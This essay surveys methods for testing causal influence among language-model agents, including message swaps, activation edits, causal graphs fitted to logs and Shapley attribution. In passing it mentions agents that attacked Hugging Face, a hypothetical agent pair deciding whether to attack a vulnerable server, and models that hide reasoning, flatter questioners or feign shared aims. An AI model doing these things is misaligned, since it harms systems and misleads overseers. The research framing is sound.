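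In the code task, one agent knows which of ten slots it needs, and the other has the table of codes but doesn't know which slot that is. A receiver that ignored wrong messages should have stayed near 10%, so the receiver that scored 0% must have been using them. When the experimenters changed an entry in the table, the receiver gave the new code every time.

These effects are strong partly because the experimenters trained for them. In the chain task, training rewarded messages that distinguished between such pairs of facts. The results show that this channel can carry a fact and that the receiver will act on it, but not that agents would communicate this way without such training.

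In the science task, each agent had one of the two facts needed to choose among eight answers. The researchers report a content effect of 34 points, the difference between right and wrong messages. Only 8.2 of these points are an improvement over silence, and the other 25.8 are harm done by a misleading message. What the messages carried is also unclear, because the researchers had trained the messages to preserve the label of the correct answer, so the sender may have been passing on its guess rather than its fact. Marincat's same-value swap could test this. If only the guess matters, a message from an unrelated question with the same answer label should work just as well, but the researchers required replacements to have a different label.

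The study therefore tests one influence at a time, from the sender's information to the receiver's answer. The code task suggests a fuller high-level model, in which a request leads to a lookup and then a reply. But the reported fact swaps change only the table entry, so they don't test whether the first message carries the slot number separately from everything else.

### Following an edit through the rest of the game

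In Marincat's relay, each copy sends only one message, and messages travel in one direction. In a conversation or repeated game, the effects of an edit can pass back and forth between the agents.

Suppose two agents start a ten-round game by choosing A, and each then copies its partner's previous action. An experimenter makes agent 1 choose B in round 3. If the rest of the record is held fixed, this changes only agent 2's choice in round 4. If the game continues from the edit, agent 1 copies that B in round 5, agent 2 copies it again in round 6, and so on through round 10, for a total of seven changed actions after the edit.

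The frozen record can also hide an influence. If agent 2 instead chooses B only after its partner has chosen B twice in a row, the edit in round 3 has no effect on round 4. But making agent 1 choose B from round 3 on would change agent 2's behaviour from round 5 onwards.

This is why Lorè and colleagues let their agents keep playing after removing a direction from their activations. They also measured the immediate effect of *adding* the direction at a single choice, by taking the change in the log-odds of A over B per unit added and subtracting the change for a random direction. The table compares this effect with the percentage-point change in switching when they removed the direction throughout 60 games.

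| Layer | Qwen: immediate effect | Qwen: switching | Falcon: immediate effect | Falcon: switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.099 | +1.6 | 0.030 | −5.0 |
| 20 | 0.098 | +9.9 | 0.035 | +58.1 |
| 22 | 0.209 | +64.0 | 0.028 | +52.0 |
| 24 | 0.162 | +36.5 | 0.025 | +13.3 |
| 26 | 0.130 | −3.4 | 0.023 | +30.6 |
| 28 | 0.121 | +7.6 | 0.022 | +1.9 |

The immediate effect poorly predicts what happens over a whole game. In Qwen, the immediate effect was almost identical at layers 18 and 20, but only the edit at layer 20 clearly increased switching. The immediate effect was even larger at layer 26, where removing the direction didn't increase switching at all. Feedback between the agents may not fully explain this mismatch, since adding a direction and removing it are different operations.

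The Qwen agents edited at layer 22 still chose confidently in each round, so the edit made them alternate rather than play at random. Measuring how undecided they were in a single round would not have revealed the alternation.

Frozen histories cause a further problem when the effect of a message depends on what came before it. Lorè and colleagues replayed Gemma's choices with a message about maximising the partner's own score, and again with a message about mutual benefit. Compared with the mutual-benefit message, the self-serving one raised expected switching by 11.9 points if the partner had just chosen A, but lowered it by 24.3 points if the partner had just chosen B. The average effect over recorded games therefore depends on how often the partner chose B in them. If an edit makes B more common, that average no longer applies to the resulting game.

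The same feedback makes a high-level model harder to test. If the model predicts each action correctly 95% of the time when given the true history, and its errors are independent, it will predict all 20 actions in a ten-round game correctly only 36% of the time. When it has to generate its own history, early errors can lead to more errors, although some groups of agents will return to the same behaviour anyway. A score for single choices therefore measures something different from a score for whole games. Tests of language-model agents also need repeated runs because the agents choose words partly at random.

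Lorè and colleagues removed the direction at every choice of action, so the edit applied to both players. Continuing the game therefore doesn't by itself show how much one agent influenced the other, because the extra switching combines the edit's direct effect on each agent with each agent's response to a partner that has also changed. To separate these effects, an experimenter could edit only agent 1 and compare its behaviour in two continuations, one where agent 2 responds freely and one where agent 2's messages and actions are copied from the unedited game. The difference would be the part of the edit's effect on agent 1 that passes through agent 2.

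The experiment tests whether editing one internal component affects whole games. It has no high-level model that predicts what each agent will do after the edit.

The timing of messages also matters. In the code task, a single exchange just before the answer gave only 10.8% accuracy, because the agent with the table learned too late which slot to look up. On the science questions, a single late exchange gave 87.8%, compared with 80.8% from four rounds of exchange. The researchers suggest that early messages disturbed agents that could have interpreted their own facts independently. In either task, a high-level model that records what was sent but not when would mispredict the result of one of the two schedules.

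### Several agents' internal states at once

No published study appears to have aligned one high-level causal model with the internal states of several language-model agents at once. Current work on such alignment typically tests a high-level model against a single language model, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* does. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* presents a theory for several agents, but mentions language models only as a possible application.

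Existing methods suggest what such a test could look like. Suppose agent A finds out whether a server is vulnerable and tells agent B, which then decides whether to attack. The high-level model could have four variables: A's belief about the server, the content of A's message, B's belief and B's action. A test might proceed as follows:

1. Using separate training runs, learn one alignment map for A's belief and another for B's.
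2. Take a run in which the server is safe, and replace the part of A's state that holds its belief with the corresponding part from a run in which the server is vulnerable.
3. Let A write a new message, and check whether it reports a vulnerable server.
4. Give B the new message, and check whether the part of B's state that holds its belief matches the predicted value.
5. Let both agents continue, and compare their later messages and actions with the high-level model's predictions.

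Checking each link matters because B's action could match the model's prediction for the wrong reason. For example, editing A's state might produce a confused message, and B might attack because the message confused it. The experimenter should also swap B's belief directly while keeping A's message fixed. If B's action then follows the swapped belief, this supports the claim that the message affects B's action through that belief, provided the swap doesn't work through a dormant pathway.

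Two alignment maps also give a search more freedom than one, so the precautions for a single network become more important. A flexible map for A could compute the answer that B is supposed to work out and write it into A's state in a form that ends up in the message. B would then only have to follow an instruction, but the final action would still match the high-level model. It would help to test the maps on untrained networks and new facts, and to replace B with an agent that lacks the information B is supposed to combine with A's message. If that agent still gives the predicted answer, the answer must have been computed before the message reached it.

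## Can interaction logs reveal who influences whom?

Swapping messages or editing activations requires agents that a researcher can run again. An easier method, called causal discovery, is to fit a causal graph to a record of what the agents did and infer influence from its arrows. Sometimes researchers have only the record, as with most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The main danger is that very different causal models can produce identical logs.

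### Two agents and one prompt

Suppose agents A and B run on the same language model and receive the same prompt. Each answers "yes" exactly when the prompt contains a certain flag, which it does half the time. Neither sees the other's answer.

| Runs | How often B says "yes" |
|---|---|
| A happened to say "yes" | 100% |
| A happened to say "no" | 0% |
| Someone forces A to say "yes" | 50% |
| Someone forces A to say "no" | 50% |

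In the logs, A's answer perfectly predicts B's. If A usually answers first, the timestamps are also consistent with A influencing B. But forcing A's answer doesn't change B's, because B responds only to the flag.

Collecting more logs doesn't help, because the logs would look the same if A read the flag and B copied A. The two models differ only in what they predict when someone intervenes. Song and Cai (2027) prove a general version of this in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*. Even the best possible predictor trained on logs has a mean squared error under intervention at least as large as the squared gap between its prediction and the true average. Here the prediction after a forced "yes" is 1 ("yes"), but the true average is 1/2, so the gap contributes 1/4 to the error. B's own variation adds another 1/4.

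Recording the prompt helps only if the agents sometimes depart from it. In the example, A's answer and the flag always agree, so the logs contain no runs in which B responds to one without the other. If A misread the flag in one run out of ten, then in some runs the flag would be present and A would say "no", but B would still say "yes". A method that had the prompts could then correctly leave out the arrow from A to B. Without the prompts, B would say "yes" after 90% of A's yeses and 10% of A's noes, which would still look like strong influence.

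Copies of one model also share their training, so they may respond similarly to features of the input that nobody recorded. This may explain why the pairs of Qwen agents alternated in step without exchanging messages.

### From logs to a score for each agent

*MACIE* describes a way to get from logs to a number for each agent's contribution:

1. Learn a graph over the state of the environment, each agent's action and the outcome. One suggested method, the PC algorithm, starts with a line between every pair of variables and removes a line if the two are independent once some of the others are held fixed.
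2. Fit an equation for each variable by regression on the variables that have arrows into it.
3. Simulate interventions. Replace one agent's actions with those of a baseline policy, use the equations to work out how the other agents and the environment respond, and record how much the outcome falls.
4. Repeat this for different groups of agents and combine the results into a Shapley value for each agent.

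The standard PC algorithm assumes that no unrecorded variable affects two recorded ones. An unrecorded prompt shared by A and B breaks this assumption, so the algorithm would keep the line between them. A rule that earlier events cause later ones would then turn that line into an arrow.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Let *v*(*S*) be the outcome when only the agents in group *S* follow their own policies and the rest follow the baseline. For *n* agents, agent *i*'s value is

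φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out *i*. This is the average change that *i* makes on joining, if the agents join one at a time in a random order.

Suppose two agents post the same password, and a third agent's login rate, *v*, is 1 if at least one of them posts it and 0.3 if neither does. Removing either poster alone changes nothing, so each has an individual effect of zero. But whichever poster joins first raises the login rate by 0.7 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.35, averaged over both orders. The two values add up to 0.7, the effect of both posters together. Shapley values can therefore give credit to duplicated causes that the but-for test misses.

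They are only as good as *v*, though. In the shared prompt example, suppose the flag is present, the team earns 1 if B says "yes", and the baseline policy is to toss a coin. The table compares the true earnings with those from a fitted model in which B copies A.

| Who follows their own policy | True earnings | Earnings if B copied A |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A only | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B only | 1 | 1/2 |
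| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **A's Shapley value** | **0** | **1/4** |
| **B's Shapley value** | **1/2** | **1/4** |

The fitted model gives A half the credit for a result that A had no part in. Both columns add up to 1/2, so checking the sums wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### Did anyone check the fitted model?

The experiments in *MACIE* cover 90 episodes of four small simulated tasks, with two or three agents each. The agents move around a grid, spread out over landmarks, chase prey or control traffic lights. They follow simple greedy rules, so none is a language model, and the baseline policy acts at random. On the grid, the agents' Shapley values were 4.867 and 5.333. The agent with the higher value also had the higher skill setting, which the paper presents as validation.

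The fitted equations explained between 62% and 78% of the variance in the data, but the paper never compares their predictions with what happens when someone replaces an agent. A good fit doesn't show that those predictions are correct. In the shared-prompt example, "B copies A" explains all of the variance in B's answers but is wrong about every forced answer.

It is also unclear where the counterfactual results came from. The method calls for computing them with the fitted equations, but the discussion of computing time refers to simulating episodes. If the original simulator produced them, the interventions were real, but the scores are not evidence about the fitted graph. If the fitted equations produced them, nobody has checked the scores.

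Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The two agents on the grid scored 4.20 and 5.80 before the Shapley step, a gap of 1.60, but afterwards the gap was 0.47. With only two agents, the Shapley step can't change the gap, which equals *v*({1}) − *v*({2}) both before and after. The two pairs of scores therefore can't both be accurate for the same *v*. Sampling error is one possible reason, since the method drew 15 random groups, although only four exist and an exact calculation would have been easy. The paper also describes all three traffic-light agents as helpful, but its table gives each a negative score.

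The paper's "synergy index" has a similar problem. It subtracts the sum of the agents' solo scores from the group's score, then divides by the larger of the two. The index was clearly positive on two tasks, which the paper presents as emergent intelligence. But the scores on both tasks were negative, and dividing by a negative number reverses the sign. On the landmark task, a group score of −73.4 and an index of 0.461 imply, by the formula as written, that the solo scores added up to about −50.3, so the group did worse than the sum.

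### Treating actions as interventions

Song and Cai try to overcome the limits of passive records with a method called CausalCompose. It analyzes the functional parts of a system that an agent operates, such as a shop's payment and shipping services, rather than separate agents. When the agent acts on one part, the method records the action as "intervention-like evidence" and looks for a matching response in another part. It then checks whether the direction and delay are consistent over repeated runs.

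An executed action can replace an intervention only if whatever caused the action doesn't also affect the outcome. That may hold for a payment service whose response depends only on the request it receives. It doesn't hold for A and B, because the flag causes both to say "yes". In the logs, B's "yes" would follow A's every time, with a steady delay, so CausalCompose would accept the arrow from A to B. Song and Cai's theorem concerns hidden causes of this kind, so it explains why interventions are necessary but doesn't show that executed actions can replace them.

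The rule for accepting an arrow is also lenient, since a single confirmed trial is enough. Let *q* be the chance that the relevant action takes place in a trial and *r* the chance that the method detects the response. Song and Cai prove that with *m* true arrows and at least *N* independent trials of each,

probability of missing any true arrow ≤ *m* exp(−*Nqr*)

With 10 true arrows, *q* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.8, 14 trials of each keep this probability below 5%. More trials help the rule find true arrows, but they also make it accept more false ones, which the theorem doesn't limit. If an unrelated pair has a 5% chance of seeming to match in any one trial, the rule will accept a false arrow between them 51% of the time after 14 trials and 92% of the time after 50.

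In a synthetic system with known causes, a predictor trained on event sequences had a squared error of 0.043, which rose to 16.309 when researchers strengthened a hidden cause. A causal model's error stayed at 0.040, but the researchers had given that model the true graph. In another test, on 140 recorded traces, the recovered graph matched the reference graph exactly.

Song and Cai also measured whether the method helps a language-model agent finish its tasks in ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

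| Method | ALFWorld | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictive model | 41.79% | 38.10% | 18.19% |
| Model trained on sequences | 37.31% | 33.33% | 33.33% |
| True causal graph | 42.54% | 52.38% | 23.81% |
| CausalCompose | 49.55% | 54.86% | 39.05% |

CausalCompose did best on all three, beating even the true graph, so its advantage can't come from more accurate arrows. The full method also checks whether an action's prerequisites hold and compares predicted with actual results. In a separate test, highlighting the current goal raised success with the true graph from 45% to 75% without changing the graph. Higher task success is therefore weak evidence that a fitted graph is correct. Song and Cai also caution against treating results without confidence intervals as precise rankings.

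### Cutting links between agents

In *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, He and colleagues (August 2026) study separate agents that send each other messages. They look for links that a team can do without, using a method they describe as "Granger-style", after Granger causality, a test of whether one variable improves predictions of another. On records alone, that test would be misleading because of the shared prompt. But Li and colleagues intervene by blocking a link and running the team again.

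For each link, they run the team five times with the link and five times without it. The link's score is

0.8 × (fall in accuracy without the link) + 0.2 × (rise in disagreement among the five final answers)

with negative changes counted as zero. A team with six links therefore needs 60 runs for one question. To avoid this cost later, the researchers use 40 questions from each benchmark to train a small network, which predicts the links and agents to keep from the question, the agents' roles and the existing links.

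They tested the method with Qwen3 8B on six benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and programming, starting from teams designed by four other methods. Removing a quarter of the links and a fifth of the agents cut token use by 20.1% to 25.6%. Average accuracy rose by 0.44 to 1.09 percentage points, although accuracy fell in 7 of the 24 combinations of design method and benchmark. The table shows results for other amounts of pruning with one of the design methods.

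| Links removed | Agents removed | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | +0.42 | −1.7% |
| 50% | None | +0.15 | −2.2% |
| 75% | None | +0.51 | −5.3% |
| 25% | 20% | +1.09 | −25.1% |
| 25% | 40% | −0.91 | −42.6% |

The first three rows are the most informative about influence. These teams lost three quarters of their links without losing average accuracy, so drawing an arrow for every message channel would greatly exaggerate how much the agents depend on one another to answer correctly. Most of the savings came from removing agents rather than links.

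The score for an individual link is much less certain. Suppose a team gets a question right 60% of the time whether or not a certain link exists. In five runs with the link and five without, the link will still appear to help 37% of the time. The researchers used a low-randomness setting, which should reduce this noise by making many answers the same in every run. Training on many questions should also average out some of the remaining noise.

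Testing links one at a time can also miss duplicates, like the two posts of the same password. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they don't score combinations of links because there are too many. They do run the whole pruned team, which would reveal a serious loss from removing several links together.

A pruned team isn't a high-level model of the original. The two could be equally accurate but answer different questions correctly, or they could respond differently to a misleading message. The experiments compare the teams' accuracy and cost, but don't test whether the smaller team can be used to predict what the larger one would do after an intervention.

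### Responsibility when the model is given

These difficulties don't arise if the rules of the system are known. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) assumes a concurrent stochastic game, which specifies every state, every action and the probability of each next state. This game is similar to those that Kerkhove and her co-authors build from causal models, but it is probabilistic.

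In their example, two self-driving cars approach an icy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If the first car had braked, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.2. For the second car, the probability is 0.6. A crash happens only if neither car stops. Mu and Najib define *v*(*S*) as the probability of a crash when the cars in *S* do what they did and the others do their best to prevent it:

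- *v*(neither car) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12
- *v*(first car) = 0.6, since the second car brakes but may slide
- *v*(second car) = 0.2
- *v*(both cars) = 1

The Shapley values follow:

first car = ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64

second car = ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24

They add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided. The first car bears more responsibility because its brakes were more likely to work. If both cars had braked and still crashed, neither would bear any responsibility.

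Even here, responsibility scores depend on the baseline and mean little without it. With a random baseline like the one in *MACIE*, where a car outside the group brakes half of the time, the scores would be 0.36 and 0.16. Neither pair of scores is wrong, because each uses a different baseline.

The Shapley value guarantees some properties that Mu and Najib want, such as equal shares for agents that contribute equally and none for an agent that contributes nothing. They also claim, apparently wrongly, that an agent's share never falls when the outcome is widened to include more possibilities, provided the wider outcome is avoidable. Suppose a delivery agent takes a route that always makes the parcel late, when the only other route never makes parcels late but loses 90% of them. The agent's responsibility for "late" is 1 − 0 = 1, but its responsibility for "late or lost" is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

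Mu and Najib prove that these scores can be computed with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. The computation can still be slow, because the number of groups doubles with each added agent. The agents in their games also choose based on the current state alone, while language-model agents respond to a long history. Including that history in the state would enormously increase the number of states. The larger obstacle is that nobody has such a complete specification for a group of language-model agents outside simple laboratory games, and estimating one from logs would bring back the shared-prompt problem.

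### Checks that would make a fitted graph a tested one

A fitted graph is a proposed high-level model, so testing it means intervening on the agents themselves. Several checks matter here:

- **Define each intervention.** "Make A say yes" could mean replacing the text that B receives or rewriting A's instructions. The graph might be right about one and wrong about the other.
- **Hold some interventions back.** Fit the graph without them, then carry them out on the running agents to measure the abstraction error.
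- **Test pairs with no arrow.** Otherwise a graph that leaves out real influences could pass every test.
- **Break up common causes.** Give the two agents different prompts, or run one of them on a different model, and see whether the association survives.
- **Intervene on several agents at once.** This can reveal duplicated messages that hide each other's effects.

A first test of a suspected arrow can take only ten runs. If B copies A, B will say "yes" every time someone forces A to. If both only read the flag, and A is forced to say "yes" on ten randomly chosen prompts, B has a 1 in 1,024 chance of saying "yes" all ten times. The test can therefore separate two explanations that no number of logs could.

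Logs are still useful for deciding what to test. A system of 1,200 agents has more than 1.4 million ordered pairs, and a graph fitted to the agents' messages could cut these to a list short enough for experiments. If nobody can rerun the agents, the best substitute is an accident that resembles an experiment, such as a network fault that drops some messages at random. Comparing the agents that missed a message with those that received it could support a causal claim, as long as the fault was unrelated to what the agents were doing.

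## How much detail can be left out, and can people use what remains?

A causal graph of 1,200 agents could pass all of these checks and still be too large for anyone to use. Making it smaller means dropping details, and each dropped detail may make it less accurate.

Suppose again that two reviewers each send a score of 0, 1 or 2, and that the decider approves when the scores add up to at least 3. Three of the nine possible pairs of scores lead to approval. The table compares several ways of summarising the scores. For each, it gives the number of combinations the summary distinguishes and the number of pairs the best rule based on it gets right.

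| What the summary records | Combinations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores in full | 9 | 9 of 9 |
| One score in full, and whether the other is at least 1 | 6 | 8 of 9 |
| Whether each score is at least 1 | 4 | 8 of 9 |
| Whether each score is 2 | 4 | 7 of 9 |
| Whether the first score is 2 | 2 | 7 of 9 |
| Nothing (always predict rejection) | 1 | 6 of 9 |

Recording whether each score is at least 1 takes no more room than recording whether each is 2, but it gets one more pair right. The only mistake is (1, 1), which has the same record as the three pairs that lead to approval. Adding the full value of one score still leaves one mistake.

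The ranking also depends on how often each score occurs. Suppose each reviewer independently sends a score of 1 in 80% of cases, 0 in 10% and 2 in 10%. Recording only whether each score is 2 now gives the right decision in 98% of cases, if the rule changes to "approve when at least one score is 2". Recording only whether each score is at least 1 gives the right decision in 83% of cases, which is no better than always predicting rejection.

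A very small summary can be exact. A single yes-or-no variable, whether the scores add up to at least 3, predicts all nine decisions. But it merges the two reviewers, so it can't represent a change to only one of them. Anyone studying who influences whom therefore has to decide which interventions a summary must cover before comparing summaries by size.

### Averaging over the missing detail

In an exact abstraction, a modeller can merge two values of a variable only if they have the same effects on the rest of the high-level model, whatever the random inputs. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call this the abstract invariance condition. They point out that researchers generally assume the condition holds without being able to check it, and that compressing data without considering causes probably violates it.

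Their alternative, a projected abstraction, lets the modeller merge values with different effects. An intervention on the high-level model then stands for a random choice among the low-level interventions that translate into it. Each is weighted by the probability of its low-level values in ordinary operation, given the variables that directly affect them. The discarded detail becomes a random input to the high-level model.

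In one of their examples, two insurance companies offer three plans. Plans 1 and 3 lead to approval of a claim with probability 0.9, and plan 2 with probability 0.1. Half of each company's customers get plan 3, which is expensive. The rest get one of the two cheap plans, which is plan 1 for 80% of them at the first company but only 20% at the second. If an analyst merges plans 1 and 2 into "cheap", the probability of approval under a cheap plan is

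first company: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

second company: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan, but in the summary it still affects approval after someone fixes the plan as "cheap". The summary's graph therefore needs a new arrow from the company to approval.

The same thing can happen with messages. Suppose agent A sends B a password if it has found one and a greeting otherwise, but the high-level model records only that A sent a message. The model then needs an arrow straight from A's discovery to B's action, even though all the influence passes through the message. Someone who read the graph literally might look for a second channel between the agents. If agent C reads the message too, the model also needs a hidden common cause of B's and C's actions, which is the message content it left out.

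Xia and Bareinboim tested whether such arrows matter, using coloured images of handwritten digits. The digit affected the image, the image determined a colour label, and the summary recorded only whether the image was light or dark. A model without the extra arrow never learned the right answer, however much data it had. Adding the arrow let the model improve with more data and gave it a lower error than a model trained on the full images.

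They also prove that, if each intervention has the weighted meaning, one can build a projected abstraction that correctly answers every question about the high-level variables, including counterfactual ones. Building it this way requires the full low-level model. Without that model, researchers can use the graph with its extra arrows to tell which questions they can still answer from limited data.

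However, the weighted meaning may not be the one the user needs. If the reviewers' summary records only whether each score is 2, and all scores are equally common, then "set the first score to something other than 2" means choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability. The decider then approves 1/6 of the time, which is not the approval rate for a score of 0 or for a score of 1. The weights also describe ordinary behaviour, so, like an average error, they are a poor guide when agents choose messages to produce a particular effect.

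### Keeping what matters for one outcome

A modeller can instead start from a single outcome and keep only the details that help explain it. Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, do this for models in which an agent repeatedly picks an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and that action. Their main example is an electric taxi that has to deliver a passenger without running out of battery. The model has 93 states on a 3 × 3 grid and about 10 million on a 100 × 100 grid. Whether a passenger is on board doesn't affect the risk of running out of battery, so a summary concerned only with that risk can leave this detail out.

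The method merges two states if exactly the same causes hold in both. A cause here is a set of facts about the state that guarantees the outcome, and from which one can't remove any fact without losing the guarantee. If the outcome is approval by the decider, there are two causes:

- the first score is at least 1 and the second is 2;
- the first score is 2 and the second is at least 1.

Only the first cause holds for (1, 2), only the second for (2, 1), both for (2, 2), and neither for the other six pairs. These four groups predict all nine decisions correctly. Recording whether each score is at least 1 also gives four combinations, but gets one decision wrong. However, the groups no longer describe each reviewer separately. If someone raises the second score to 2, some pairs in the group of six lead to approval and others don't.

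For this reason, the merged states also need a rule for what happens next. Suppose an action leads to some state with probability 0.1 from one member of a group and 0 from the other. Schmidt and colleagues compare three options:

- use the average, 0.05;
- record the range from 0 to 0.1;
- treat the choice of member as a move by an imaginary opponent.

They prove that the range and the opponent both give bounds that contain the correct value for the detailed model. The average has no such guarantee. In one small example, the best achievable chance of reaching a target is 0.6, but averaging gives 0.5 after one merger and 1 after another. For a summary meant to warn about rare failures, a range seems safer to me than the weighted average in a projected abstraction, because the range shows how much the missing detail could matter.

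In 13 of 14 benchmark models, the simplest version of the method kept less than 20% of the states. A finer version, which merges states in several rounds, usually kept more, but it gave narrow bounds on 10 benchmarks and good policies on 5. Removing whole variables, a more common approach, left the model unchanged in 38% of the benchmarks, because every variable mattered somewhere.

This method still has to solve the large model first to find which states lead to the outcome, and some searches for causes were unfinished after 12 hours. The researchers therefore also tried finding causes in a small version of a model and applying them to a larger one. The summaries stayed small, but the resulting policies ranged from nearly optimal to the worst possible. Similarly, causes found in a group of 10 agents might not carry over to a group of 1,200.

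### Combining partial models

Sometimes researchers have already studied different parts of a system in different amounts of detail. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* describes how to fit several detailed models into one coarser model. In its example, one model covers human hunting, squirrels, deer and berry bushes, and another covers wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. The shared model has only humans, predators, deer and squirrels. It leaves out the bushes, adds wolves and eagles together as predators, and adds red and fallow deer together as deer.

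Whether detail can be dropped depends on the paths between variables. For any two variables in the overlap between the shared model and a detailed model, one may affect the other, either directly or through variables outside the overlap, if and only if the same is true of the corresponding clusters in the detailed model. A similar rule applies to shared causes. As in α-abstraction, the modeller may still merge values that have different effects, but this introduces some error.

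That condition conflicts with projected abstraction in the insurance example. Merging the cheap plans requires a new arrow from the company to approval, but the detailed model has no path between them that avoids the plan, so an embedding can't include the arrow, and any embedding that merges those plans will have some error.

The paper also uses embeddings to combine data from two models. In a simulation, it estimates how deer and squirrel numbers vary together. The estimate's divergence from the true distribution was 0.34 with 2,000 samples from the first model, 0.77 with 4,000 from the second, and 0.22 with both. The paper attributes the improvement to the larger number of samples. But the second dataset was twice as large as the first and gave a worse estimate, so sample size can't be the whole explanation.

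Even if each detailed model fits the shared model perfectly, the detailed models may fit other shared models just as well. Suppose one team has modelled how a planning agent affects a coding agent, and another has modelled how the coding agent affects a reviewing agent. If neither team studied the planner and the reviewer together, several shared models could match both teams' results but differ in whether the planner influences the reviewer directly. The paper conjectures that the shared model is unique if every arrow and every shared cause falls within at least one of the detailed models.

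Simple models of the *same* system can also complement one another. For the reviewers, "approve when both scores are at least 1" fails only on (1, 1), and "approve when both scores are 2" gets that pair right. Using the second rule for (1, 1) and the first for everything else gets all nine decisions right. But choosing between the rules here requires knowing both scores exactly, so the combination saves nothing. It would help if an easily recognised feature of the input showed which rule to use. *Bucketing the Good Apples* groups the inputs of a single network, which is one way to look for such a feature.

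### Testing whether people understand

All these methods reduce a model's size, but that doesn't necessarily make it understandable to people. The smallest benchmarks in the taxi study have on the order of 10,000 states, so keeping just under 20% of them would leave almost 2,000. Even a model with two variables is little use if nobody knows what they mean.

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) makes this second requirement explicit. It defines an interpretation as a partial mapping from a model's parts to human-friendly terms. One part of the mapping gives meanings to variables, such as "this variable is brightness", and another gives meanings to their values, such as "0 is dark". The mapping specifies what each part is supposed to mean, but not whether a reader can use the parts together to predict what will happen.

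Whether people can use what remains has to be tested on people. No published user study appears to have done this for an account validated by causal abstraction, either of a single network or of a group of agents. Xia and Bareinboim measured errors and compared generated images, and Schmidt and colleagues measured size, bounds and the quality of policies, all without involving readers.

A suitable study would ask participants to predict the effects of interventions that they hadn't seen, then compare their answers with what the agents do. Asking whether the explanation seems clear isn't enough, because a just-so story can seem clear too. The participants could be in four groups:

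- one reads the agents' messages;
- one reads a summary written by a language model;
- one gets the validated causal model;
- one gets a causal model of the same size with some arrows deliberately wrong.

If the last two groups do equally well, the correct arrows didn't help, and any advantage over the other groups came from the format. Most questions should concern cases where the model and an obvious guess give different answers, because the two score almost the same across all nine pairs. Someone who always predicts that the decider will reject the work gets six right, and someone who perfectly applies "approve when both scores are 2" gets only seven.

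Such a study could also show how much detail to keep. Suppose, for illustration, that people apply the full table of nine pairs correctly 85% of the time and the rule "approve when both scores are at least 1" correctly 98% of the time. They would predict correctly 85% of the time with the exact model and about 87% of the time with the simpler one, which is wrong about (1, 1). The less faithful model would be more useful to them, unless (1, 1) was the case they most needed to predict. If a computer applied the table, the exact model would do better. The right amount of detail therefore depends on who uses the model, what they use it for and what help they have.

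### Reading the messages and asking the agents

Because language-model agents communicate in ordinary language, an investigator can instead read what they wrote to one another or ask them why they acted as they did, which isn't possible with weather systems or ordinary simulations. In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes groups of such agents unusually easy to study, even though each agent is complex and opaque. They mean agents with lasting memory, shared tools and the ability to act without a prompt.

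If text is the only channel between two agents, their messages contain everything that either could have learned from the other. Reading them doesn't require access to the agents' activations or choosing high-level variables in advance. Agents also leave traces in shared files and written memories, which experimenters can edit before running the agents again. Najarro and colleagues cite a simulated society in which researchers used the agents' memory records to work out how information had spread. In another, called TerraLingua, an observer agent called the "AI Anthropologist" reconstructs the society's history from logs and things the agents made.

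However, a person who understands a message may not know how it affected the receiver. In Lorè and colleagues' replays, an irrelevant remark about the colour of the sky made Qwen more decided, an effect that would be hard to guess from the words. People also can't read the messages when agents exchange internal numbers instead of text, as in the systems that Zhang and Emu examined.

Asking agents for their reasons raises further problems because, as Najarro and colleagues acknowledge, models can hide their reasoning, flatter the person asking or pretend to share their developers' aims. They describe written reasoning as unreliable on its own, and models' ability to report on their internal states as real but limited. They therefore recommend checking self-reports against other kinds of evidence. They support their argument with a review of earlier work, but don't test whether questioning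 agents helps people predict a group's behaviour.

Questioning many agents may add less evidence than it seems to. If 100 copies of one model all say that they joined an attack because of an exploit on the message board, their agreement could come from their shared training. If another AI agent asks the questions and reads the answers, it can be swayed by the reasoning of the agents it studies, a problem METR had with analysts. A question can also change the behaviour under study if it stays in the agent's context, so it is better to ask a copy of the agent and then discard the copy.

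I think a self-report is most useful as a proposed high-level model. If an agent says "I joined because of the exploit", an experimenter can remove the exploit and run the agent again. If the agent still joins, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete. If it doesn't join, the report has passed one test. Questioning the agent thus gives the experimenter a hypothesis to test with causal abstraction, one that would otherwise have taken much longer to find.

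### Looking at internal states

Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025), in *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, argue for looking inside the agents. They worry that studies of behaviour can show that a group of agents fails without explaining why, so a remedy that works in testing may fail in a new situation. They want researchers to trace how information from one agent's message passes through the internal components of another.

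Two failures among interacting agents can look alike from outside. In one, called toxic agreement, agents repeat and amplify one another's harmful content. In the other, groupthink, agents suppress their disagreement because of pressure to conform. If agent B endorses a harmful proposal from agent A, its reply might use the same words in either case. Replacing A's message would show whether it influenced B, but not whether B copied the content or held back an objection. Adding a third agent that dissents could reveal more, since B might then object if it had been conforming. Looking at B's activations could show more directly whether B had represented an objection before it replied.

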